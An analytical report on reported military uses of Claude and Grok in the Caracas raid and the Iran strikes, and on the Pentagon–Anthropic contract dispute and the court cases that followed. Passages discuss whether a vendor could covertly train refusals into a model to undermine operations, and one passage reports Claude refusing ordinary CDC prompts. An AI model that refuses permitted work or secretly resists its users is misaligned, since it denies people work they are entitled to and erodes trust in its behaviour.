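Officials who have explained the raid's success on the record have credited factors other than Claude. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told a conference in September that a "flawless intelligence picture" built on cyber operations had made the raid possible and enabled the troops to find and seize Maduro within four minutes of landing, according to Matishak (2026), in *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*. Trump said on the day of the raid that "a certain expertise" had turned off most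 of the lights in Caracas. Neither account gives any reason to think that Claude was decisive, though Ellis was praising his own agency, and Claude could in principle have assisted with cyber work, which Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed.

The public reports also do not identify the unit that used Claude or the Palantir product it ran in. They do not say whether Claude's output was accurate, whether a commander acted on it, or whether it affected which sites American forces bombed. The raid's success is therefore very weak evidence of how well Claude performs in military operations.

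### How the claim grew in the retelling

Other publications soon described a larger role for Claude. The headline of Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid* (2026) said that Claude helped capture Maduro, but the article itself said only that the military used Claude during the operation. The article's claim is weaker, because it would be true even if someone involved had only typed a question into Claude and the answer had made no difference.

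The most misleading version came from a specialist publication. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026), which summarised the Wall Street Journal's story on 17 February, said that "AI-enabled targeting" had reportedly helped American forces bomb several places in the Venezuelan capital. The text in To Vima does not make this claim. It mentions the bombing in a description of the mission, and the next sentence says that Anthropic's guidelines prohibit using Claude to facilitate violence. A reader could easily have inferred from these two sentences that Claude had helped choose what to bomb.

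*The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, states, citing Axios, that the military used Claude to "help plan and execute the secret operation". This loosely paraphrases what Axios' two sources said about the preparations and the active operation, and omits that Axios could not establish Claude's role.

Smaller changes also made the story sound stronger:

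- The Journal wrote that AI tools could do everything from summarising documents to controlling autonomous drones. In the Guardian, Christou (2026), in *US Military Used Anthropic’s AI Model Claude in Venezuela Raid, Report Says*, listed piloting drones as one of Claude's own capabilities, while noting that it was unclear how the military had used it.
- Axios' two sources had "knowledge of the situation". In IBTimes UK's *Report Claims US Military Used AI Model Claude in Venezuela Operation*, they had "direct knowledge".
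- An AI-translated summary of the Post's report merged two separate uses of Claude. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* said that the military had used Claude to prevent terrorist plots during the capture of Maduro.
- Martinez's headline gave AI a "key role" in the capture, but the first paragraph of the article says that its specific function remains undisclosed.

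Axios itself stopped attributing the claim to its two anonymous sources. Three days after its first story, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) stated as fact that the military had used Claude in the raid and referred readers to the earlier report. By 24 February, the claim appeared in a photo caption in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), with no mention of the sources. Axios had reason to trust its own reporting, and the court records later supported it.

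### What Anthropic's rules allowed

Many of the February stories pointed to an apparent contradiction between the reported use of Claude in the raid and Anthropic's public usage policy, the rules that ordinary customers accept. The policy forbids using Claude to develop weapons or facilitate violence. It also bars some kinds of surveillance and tracking without consent, and restricts "battlefield management applications", as SAN reported. Helping with a raid that included bombing would be hard to reconcile with those rules. Choosing sites to bomb would plainly facilitate violence, and even searching intercepted calls for Maduro's location could count as tracking someone without consent.

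By January 2026, however, the policy that applied to the Pentagon's work through contractors had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, according to the Northern District of California order. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The appeals court also found that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept those two bans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

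Under these terms, the military could have used Claude to translate intercepts or summarise reports about Maduro, since both are foreign intelligence analysis. The ban on mass surveillance of Americans would not have applied to tracking a Venezuelan president. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare would have applied only if Claude had selected and attacked targets without a person making the decision, and none of the reports suggests that it did.

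If Claude suggested sites to bomb and an officer approved them, that would be decision support rather than an autonomous weapon, so it would probably not have broken either ban. Other limits might still have applied. A source told Axios in February that the policy then in force had "additional restrictions" beyond the two that Anthropic was fighting to keep. Neither Axios nor the California order lists them, so it is unclear whether the policy would have allowed this use.

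The Pentagon and Anthropic both later said that the military had stayed within the rules. Michael's memo described the use that Anthropic had questioned as "clearly permitted" under Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon's main contractor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Both sides had reasons to take this position, since Michael's complaint was stronger if Anthropic had questioned a permitted use, and Anthropic wanted to show that it did not interfere in operations. But they were opponents in a bitter dispute, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the military did not break the contract.

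This does not settle whether the use was consistent with the values Anthropic advertises. Anthropic's public policy would have ruled out much of what a military does, and the company had relaxed it so the Pentagon could be a customer. People who object to Claude having any part in a deadly raid are really objecting to that decision, whatever task Claude performed.

### What Anthropic said, and how much it could see

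Anthropic's spokesperson told the Journal, Axios and Fox News that the company could not comment on whether the military had used Claude or any other model in a specific operation, "classified or otherwise". The spokesperson said that any use had to comply with Anthropic's usage policies and that the company worked closely with partners "to ensure compliance". Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, so it may not have been free to say more.

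Two days later, the spokesperson told Axios that government agencies used Claude for a wide variety of intelligence work "in line with our Usage Policy". On 26 February, Amodei responded publicly to the Pentagon's account of the executive's question to Palantir, saying that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. He did not say whether the military had used Claude in Venezuela.

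An unnamed source told Fox News that Anthropic had "visibility into classified and unclassified usage" and was confident that all of it had followed the company's policy and its partners' own rules. Axios' source, also unnamed, said the company was confident that the military had complied in every case.

The claim about visibility conflicts with what Anthropic later told the courts. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, Anthropic said it had no "direct visibility into how the model is being used" in Pentagon operations and no means of enforcing the policy there. It had a strong reason to emphasise this, because the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage its own model during a war, but the California court treated the point as undisputed. Either the Fox source was wrong or the source meant that Anthropic heard about usage indirectly, from partners such as Palantir.

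The California order explains why Anthropic could see so little. For the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic trains the model to behave safely, runs software that can detect and sometimes stop harmful use as it happens, and makes customers agree to the usage policy. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security customers and trained to handle classified material that the commercial version might refuse. Claude Gov's monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts.

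If the military used Claude Gov in the raid, which seems likely, the model could still have refused a request because of its training, but Anthropic could not have stopped anyone from using the model. The usage policy was only a promise in a contract, and Anthropic's confidence that the military had kept it must have depended largely on what Palantir and the Pentagon told the company.

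## How the raid fed the Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has linked the May agreements to the Caracas raid. By his account, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir about Claude's part in the raid, the question alarmed the Pentagon, and the Pentagon went looking for other suppliers. It is less clear whether each step caused the next, because the Pentagon and Anthropic were already arguing over contract terms before the raid.

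### The argument over terms before the raid

The Pentagon and Anthropic were on good terms when the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year contract in July 2025. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and government customers had given the company only positive feedback about Claude's performance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's limits on military use were in force throughout.

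The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. From 4 December, Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language on these points. By the time of the raid, the two sides had been arguing for at least a month over the clause that later ended their relationship.

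On 9 January 2026, six days after the raid, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a policy for every AI supplier. In his AI strategy memo, quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) explained that this language requires uses of AI to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general, rather than a higher standard specific to AI.

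The raid probably did not prompt the memo. Six days is a short time to write a strategy for the whole department, and the copy of the Department of War (2026) memo carries two tracking numbers ending in "-25", which suggests that officials opened the file in 2025. The 180 days ran out on 8 July, so Anthropic would have faced the same choice by the summer even if nobody had asked about Venezuela.

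### Anthropic's two limits

Amodei argued that the surveillance limit was needed because the law had not kept up with the technology. In a statement that Fortune (2026) reported on 27 February, he said powerful AI can combine individually harmless data, such as location records, browsing history and social ties, into a detailed picture of any American's life, and can do this for the whole population. A promise to stay within the law does not prevent such surveillance if it is legal or if its legality is unsettled.

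Amodei argued about weapons mainly on engineering grounds, writing that today's leading AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude could not currently conduct such warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. This implies that the company might have relaxed the limit as its models improved. In an email on 15 January, Amodei told Michael that Anthropic had based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

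The Pentagon mostly objected to a company setting the limits at all. The Next Web (2026) concluded from the emails, made public in a court case at the end of June, that the real dispute was over who decides how the military uses advanced AI. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a 4 December meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If he is right, this is the Pentagon's strongest argument, because an officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a software supplier's approval.

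The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the usage limits. An offer to make exceptions was also more flexible than a flat ban. But the exchange helps date the quarrel, because Michael's complaint that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military operations came from a meeting held a month before the raid.

### What Anthropic asked Palantir

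After the raid, an Anthropic executive spoke to someone at Palantir about Claude's use in it. Accounts differ on what the executive asked and what the question implied.

A senior administration official gave the first public account in February, telling Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, "indicating that they might not approve if it was". The official said the Pentagon would re-evaluate its partnership with any company that jeopardised an operation. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company "didn't make any such call to the Department of War". Two days later, a senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had contacted an executive at Palantir. This claim is compatible with Anthropic's denial, which covered only calls to the Pentagon.

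Michael's account to Pirate Wires, an online publication, was much harsher. He said a senior Anthropic executive had asked for details of Claude's role, and he accused the company of "trying to get classified information". He also alleged that Anthropic had implied it could halt an operation it did not approve of, and said a senior Palantir executive had notified the Pentagon. In his court declaration, though, he described the exchange only as a comment to a software vendor.

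Fortune reported that Anthropic called the inquiry routine, while Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their access to Claude. Anthropic suggested in court that the episode was a misunderstanding. No named Palantir executive gives Palantir's side in any of these reports. This is a serious gap, because Palantir's staff heard the question and told the Pentagon about it. A change in wording between the two conversations could account for much of the disagreement.

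The administrative record is the file of documents the Pentagon gave the court to justify its decision. According to the California order, it does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, objected on moral or legal grounds, or had some other concern. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object.

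Anthropic may have asked about the raid only to check that users were following its policies, since it could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had to ask someone. But people had just died in the raid, and Anthropic was negotiating limits on the use of its model, so a Pentagon official could reasonably have heard the question as disapproval. There is good evidence that Anthropic asked about the raid and that the question worried the Pentagon, but very little evidence that Anthropic threatened to withdraw the model.

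Anthropic could not have carried out such a threat in the way Michael feared. It supplies a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor and cannot alter it or shut it down afterwards. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it. During the litigation, the government stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could shut the model down and argued instead that it might tamper with a future version.

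The Pentagon did have one example of Claude refusing government work. In 2025, Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Nothing in the record suggests the agency thought the refusals were deliberate.

### The ultimatum and the designation

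Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods and services it considers essential. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the same two threats, citing a senior Pentagon official and a person familiar with the meeting.

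As the California judge later pointed out, the two threats were hard to reconcile because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as indispensable.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government conceded in court that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose that wider boycott.

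Michael wrote his four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March, one business day after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Fortune (2026) reported that by 6 March Amodei was describing recent talks as productive, while Michael had posted on X that there was no active negotiation. That week, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

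### Two laws, two courts and opposite results

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March.

The California case concerned a procurement law that defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. The judge blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that Congress had aimed the law at covert acts such as hidden malicious code, and that Anthropic had argued for its limits openly. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising the government. In her view, the government could not explain why "a single incident" in which an employee questioned a use of Claude led it to fear sabotage.

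Her ruling removed the government-wide ban, the boycott and the official label under that law, but left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose other suppliers.

The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a broader definition. On 8 April, the day after Trump ordered the ceasefire with Iran, the court refused to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The war therefore helped keep Anthropic out of Pentagon work in the weeks before the May announcement, though it had not caused the dispute.

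On 25 September, the same court upheld the designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, AP). According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the 2018 law did not require a bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and that the Pentagon would need new versions.

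This argument was better than the one about a remote shutdown. A company that believes its model should not do something can train the next version to refuse, and testing might not reveal every refusal. But any company that trains language models can do this, so the majority's reasoning gives the Pentagon grounds to exclude almost any AI supplier it has a dispute with.

Judge Karen Henderson made a similar point in her dissent. She thought the law covered deceptive acts but not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

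Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026).

The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee a different result. For now, the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic stands under the 2018 law, but the designation under the older law does not.

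### Whether the raid caused the break

Michael told Pirate Wires that the aftermath of the raid was the real "trigger point" in the talks. The timing partly supports his account. The California judge found no discussion in the record of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public in early 2026, and the private negotiations had been cordial. The question to Palantir is an obvious candidate for what hardened the Pentagon's attitude in January or February.

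Michael's own memo of 2 March gives the question about the operation a smaller part. He wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, when the company supposedly asked for an approval role, and when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. He put the question last and wrote that it "further compounded" the existing hostility. In their posts of 27 February, Trump and Hegseth both attacked Anthropic for trying to "strong-arm" the military over its terms, and neither mentioned Venezuela or Palantir.

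The 4 March email also fits poorly with the idea that the raid had destroyed the Pentagon's trust in Anthropic. If Michael had believed Anthropic might sabotage an operation, better contract wording should not have satisfied him. He may have had little choice, since the Iran war was four days old and the military was still using Claude. He told Amodei he was "running out of time". Even so, he was willing to keep Anthropic as a supplier if the two sides could agree on terms.

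The two courts disagreed about almost everything else, but neither identified the raid as the main cause. The appeals court wrote in April that "the impetus for the determination" was a refusal by Anthropic, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September, the majority said the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. The California judge thought the main motive was to punish Anthropic for its public criticism. The judges were answering legal questions rather than writing a history of the dispute, but they had seen far more of the documents than any reporter.

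The raid probably intensified a dispute that would have reached a crisis anyway. The Pentagon had demanded the clause in the autumn, Hegseth had set a deadline in July for putting it into contracts, and Anthropic regarded its two limits as essential to its purpose. Without the raid, the contract might have ended more quietly. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the department could have accepted.

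The raid also influenced the dispute through press coverage. The California judge blamed the Pentagon's anger on publicity, and some of the most damaging publicity in February was about Claude's reported use in Venezuela. In response to those reports, an official first told Axios that the Pentagon was re-evaluating the partnership. The effects of Anthropic's question and the news coverage are therefore hard to separate, and both may have brought the ultimatum forward.

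### From one supplier to several

When the Pentagon announced the May agreements, Michael connected them to the break. According to AP, he told CNBC that once the department learned its one partner did not want to work the way the department wanted, "we went out and made sure that we had multiple different providers". His explanation fits the deal OpenAI announced on the day of Hegseth's deadline.

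The Pentagon was already talking to other companies before its relationship with Anthropic collapsed. It had contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and when Axios first reported on the raid in mid-February, the Pentagon was discussing with all three how to use their models on classified systems. After the break, the new suppliers became replacements for Anthropic.

Michael has also given different reasons at different times. In March, he said he was shocked to realise how much the military depended on a company that might object to its operations. In September, he told reporters that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. He said the leading model can change from month to month, and troops would suffer if their only supplier fell behind. This second reason is unrelated to the raid and would have justified using several suppliers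 even if Anthropic had accepted every term.

Both reasons are plausible, and the Pentagon could have acted on both. But the September explanation suited Michael better by then, because it presented the loss of Anthropic as a step towards a sensible policy.

The migration took longer than planned. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent. He said the Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago". The Korean news report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was built into too many systems.

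Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. His comments indicate that ChatGPT and Grok now run in Maven, which was unclear when the Pentagon announced the agreements. They are weaker evidence about quality, because Michael had led the effort to replace Claude and cited no tests.

Parts of the government kept working with Anthropic while the Pentagon was removing Claude. In April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. News reports around the same time said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos. The California judge noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would seek such work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

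## AI in the opening strikes on Iran

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began at 1:15 a.m. Eastern time on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They included Revolutionary Guard headquarters, air defences, missile sites, warships and command centres, according to CENTCOM fact sheets reported by Defense One. Senior officers have confirmed that AI helped with the campaign, which is more than anyone has said on the record about the Caracas raid. But most of the detail about targets comes from unnamed sources, and most of the rest from a court filing in support of xAI, the maker of Grok.

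### What officials said on the record

On 2 March, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a long account of the opening strikes, transcribed in the U.S. Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. In his prepared remarks, he credited planners, pilots, logistics staff, intelligence agencies, and cyber and space units, but did not mention AI. Three days later, CENTCOM confirmed that its forces were using a range of AI tools to manage large amounts of data, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

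In the best-known official statement, a video released on 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said "advanced AI tools" could do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He named no system, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). On 16 April, during the ceasefire, he said he had met teams who used AI "every single day" and that humans were "always in the loop", as quoted in New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

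Cooper's statement could describe an analyst using AI to find every report on one missile brigade in seconds, or a planner receiving a finished target list from it. Both would save hours of reading. Cooper said that humans make the decision, but not how long they spend on it or what they check. *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*, published by Responsible Statecraft, pointed out that the Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires "feasible precautions" to verify that targets are military. Cooper did not describe those precautions.

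Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, was more specific the next day at a Palantir conference. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Stanley said the Maven Smart System could identify the unit best placed to strike a target and propose a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Klare presents this as a description of how the military used Maven in Iran, but the remarks he quotes are about what the software can do, and Stanley made them at an event run by the company that sells it.

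### What unnamed sources told reporters

The fullest account came from The Washington Post in early March. Its claims had different numbers of sources behind them:

- Three people familiar with Maven said it was providing real-time targeting and target prioritisation for the operations in Iran.
- Two of them said that Maven, powered by Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, given precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance.
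- One said the combination had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations and reduced Iran's ability to strike back. This person also said the AI tools evaluated strikes afterwards.

The claim that AI transformed the pace of the war therefore depends on one anonymous source. The claim about hundreds of targets has better support, but the sources said the suggestions were made during planning before the war. They did not say how many of the suggested targets American forces later struck, or how many were already in the military's files. Some later coverage left out these limits. Responsible Statecraft reported in its headline that the United States had used Claude to strike over 1,000 targets, but its article repeated the Post's "hundreds".

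The Wall Street Journal reported that CENTCOM used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", as quoted in Olson (2026), *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the Guardian reported that Palantir's system also recommends weapons, taking into account stockpiles and each weapon's past performance against similar targets, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. The legal function would be the most contentious of these, because commanders normally get that advice from a lawyer. The Guardian attributed it to Palantir's system, so it may not involve Claude.

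Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that much of this coverage exaggerated Claude's role, since Maven could already combine data and assess damage without it. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, the article says Claude helps coordinate Maven's other components but does not directly recommend targets.

The Post's sources and Joshi may both be right. If a planner asked for the missile sites in one province in order of importance, Claude might pass the request to other software, collect the results and write the answer. The planner could describe this as Claude suggesting targets, and an engineer could describe it as an interface to a database. If Claude worked this way, the important open question is whether it changed the order of the list.

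### Grok in a court filing

In June, the government named a language model, Grok, under oath. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued xAI in April, alleging that the gas turbines powering Grok's data centres lack permits required by the Clean Air Act. On 15 June, the Justice Department asked a federal court in Mississippi to let it join the case and to dismiss the lawsuit. Its filing, *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), relied on a declaration by Stanley, who called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security".

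The department's lawyers, quoting Stanley, wrote that Grok, through Maven, had "enabled" American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours of the war. Stanley did not identify any of the targets, according to a Common Dreams article carried by Asia Times.

These numbers are almost the same as the totals for the whole American campaign. In early March, Cooper said American forces had struck nearly 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions in just under 100 hours, Israel National News reported. If Stanley was referring to the same four days, he was crediting Grok with practically everything American forces hit, including targets that planners had been preparing for months. He more likely meant that Grok was part of a system that supported the whole campaign. AFP understood the sentence roughly that way, since its report in L'Orient Today, *Elon Musk's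 Grok was used in strikes on Iran* (2026), says Maven, not Grok, "enabled" the strikes.

The timing is also odd, because in mid-February the Pentagon was still discussing with xAI how to use its models on classified systems. xAI would have had to connect Grok to Maven within about two weeks for it to contribute to the opening strikes. The 96 hours could have come later, since American forces struck some 3,500 targets in the week before 11 March, which also works out at 2,000 every four days. But the 96 hours probably refers to the opening days, because the figures, including the munitions, match Cooper's.

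Stanley's declaration is strong evidence that Grok was running in Maven at some point in the war, because he was responsible for the Pentagon's AI and made the declaration under oath. But it is weak evidence of how much Grok contributed, because "enabled" could cover almost anything and the government wanted to show that cutting Grok's power supply would harm the military. The Justice Department also argued that the court had no role in reviewing its reasons for dismissal, so it was not asking the judge to test Stanley's claim.

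### The arithmetic of 1,000 targets in a day

At 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one officer approving every strike without sleeping would have had an average of 86 seconds for each. Several people normally share this work, so the time available also depends on how many there were.

The Army has compared a cell of about 20 people using Maven with an older cell of more than 2,000. Twenty people on duty for 24 hours would provide 480 person-hours, or about 29 person-minutes per target, while 2,000 people would provide 48,000 person-hours, or 48 person-hours per target. These staffing levels are illustrative because CENTCOM has not published how many people worked on the targets. The calculation also leaves out targets that staff examined and rejected, which would have taken some of the same time.

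Even 29 minutes would be shared among several offices. In Joshi's description of the process, relayed by Defense One, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners and operations staff turn the result into orders for the units. If five such stages divided the 29 minutes equally, each would get less than six minutes.

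But much of the review happened before the war, so neither 86 seconds nor 29 minutes was the real review time. Caine said the strikes followed months, and in some cases years, of planning "against this particular target set", and that American forces hit "hundreds of pre-planned targets" in the first two days. The B-2 bombers flew a 37-hour round trip from the United States with bombs for underground facilities, so someone must have chosen their targets long before they arrived. The start of the attack also depended on what Caine called an Israeli "trigger event", so the first wave had to be ready in advance.

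Spreading the work over the month of the military build-up allows much more time for each target. Twenty people working eight hours a day for 30 days would have 4,800 person-hours, or nearly five hours for each of 1,000 targets. The real figure could be higher, since the planning began earlier and probably involved more people.

Target files prepared in advance can go out of date, as happened with the school in Minab. On the first day, staff had to confirm that hundreds of older decisions were still correct. They also had to handle moving targets, such as ships and missile launchers, which nobody can fully prepare months ahead. The time pressure was probably greatest for those two jobs. Peter Asaro of the Stop Killer Robots campaign asked in the Japan Times to what degree people were "actually reviewing the specific targets", as Responsible Statecraft reported. CENTCOM could answer by publishing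 when staff last checked each target and for how long, which cannot be worked out by dividing a day by 1,000.

### How much of the pace AI explains

Cooper said the first day was nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg. If he was counting targets, the comparable day in 2003 involved somewhat more than 500. The planners of 2003 had neither Maven nor a language model, so older methods could already support more than half the pace of the Iran strikes.

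The rest reflects 23 years of improvements in weapons, sensors and communications as well as AI. A fair comparison would also account for the size of each force. If far fewer aircraft or planners did the work in 2026, AI could have contributed more than the doubling suggests. "Scale" might refer to sorties or munitions instead of targets.

The size of an attack also depends on what the president orders. In February 2024, American forces used Maven's computer vision in strikes on Iraq and Syria and hit about 85 targets. Two years later, with a newer version of the software, they hit more than ten times as many in Iran in a day. Better software probably explains little of the difference, because the 2024 strikes were a limited reprisal, while the attack on Iran began a war.

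The pace after the first day is more informative. CENTCOM counted more than 1,250 targets after 48 hours, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) listed about 6,000 after 13 days, and the 6 April edition listed more than 13,000. These totals and the figures from Caine and Cooper imply the following rates.

| Point in the campaign | Total targets struck | Approximate daily pace since the previous count |
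| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 48 hours | more than 1,250 | 250 |
| Just under 100 hours | nearly 2,000 | 350 |
| 13 days | about 6,000 | 450 |
| 6 April | more than 13,000 | 280 |

The pace of strikes seems to have dropped by about three-quarters on the second day, though the daily figures are rough because most of the totals are rounded or are minimums. The drop makes more sense if American forces used up a large stock of prepared targets and ready-to-fire missiles on the first day. There would be no obvious reason for it if the speed of the software had determined how many targets they could strike.

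The counts may not be consistent. Caine said American forces had delivered "tens of thousands" of pieces of ordnance in about two days, while Cooper counted little more than 2,000 munitions after nearly four. Perhaps Caine included interceptors and smaller ammunition. Cooper's numbers come to about one munition per target, which suggests a "target" was often a single building or vehicle rather than a whole base. An Israeli official, by contrast, counted 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Comparisons between campaigns need care because a commander who counts buildings will report many more targets than one who counts bases.

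AI may have mattered more in the later weeks than on the first day. On 11 March, President Trump told Axios there was "practically nothing left to target", as DefenseScoop reported. American forces had struck about 5,500 targets by then and struck at least 7,500 more by 6 April. Trump may have been exaggerating, but if the prepared lists were running out, staff needed to find new targets from fresh intelligence, which Maven is supposed to speed up. The White House's final accounting included 1,450 "industrial base" targets, according to Klare, so the campaign extended well beyond missile sites and air defences.

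This also lends some support to Joshi's criticism of "operational excellence" without a "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the war's aims. Software that keeps producing plausible targets can make a campaign easier to continue without bringing it closer to its goal. The drive to find targets faster than an enemy can respond dates back to the Vietnam War and Cold War nuclear planning, according to Defense One, so AI did not create this problem.

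### Why the military kept using Claude

Caine said Trump's final order for the strikes reached CENTCOM at 3:38 p.m. on 27 February. Trump ordered the government to drop Claude at about the same time, and the bombing began about nine hours later. Semafor's *US military is using Claude in Iran amid Anthropic feud* (2026) reported on 4 March that the military was still using the model.

The order gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, so using it on 28 February was allowed. Many reports still described its use as a contradiction, and The Decoder called it a "striking paradox".

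The practical reason for the delay was that the Pentagon had no replacement ready. Two people told the Post that the military would keep using Claude until it could phase in another model, according to The News. By then most parts of the military used Claude daily, two people told the newspaper, and Olson wrote that removing it would take months. Some defence technology firms had already switched to other models, Semafor reported, but CENTCOM would have had to test a new model and retrain its staff while still using Claude in a bombing campaign.

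One of the Post's sources said commanders had become so dependent on the system that if Amodei told the military to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it. The remark is good evidence of how worried officials were, although Amodei could not switch the model off. The more realistic problem was that the Pentagon would stop receiving new versions while rival models improved. Whatever Claude contributed to the strikes, the Pentagon was fighting a war with software from a company it was trying to drop, which gave it a strong reason to get other suppliers onto its classified networks.

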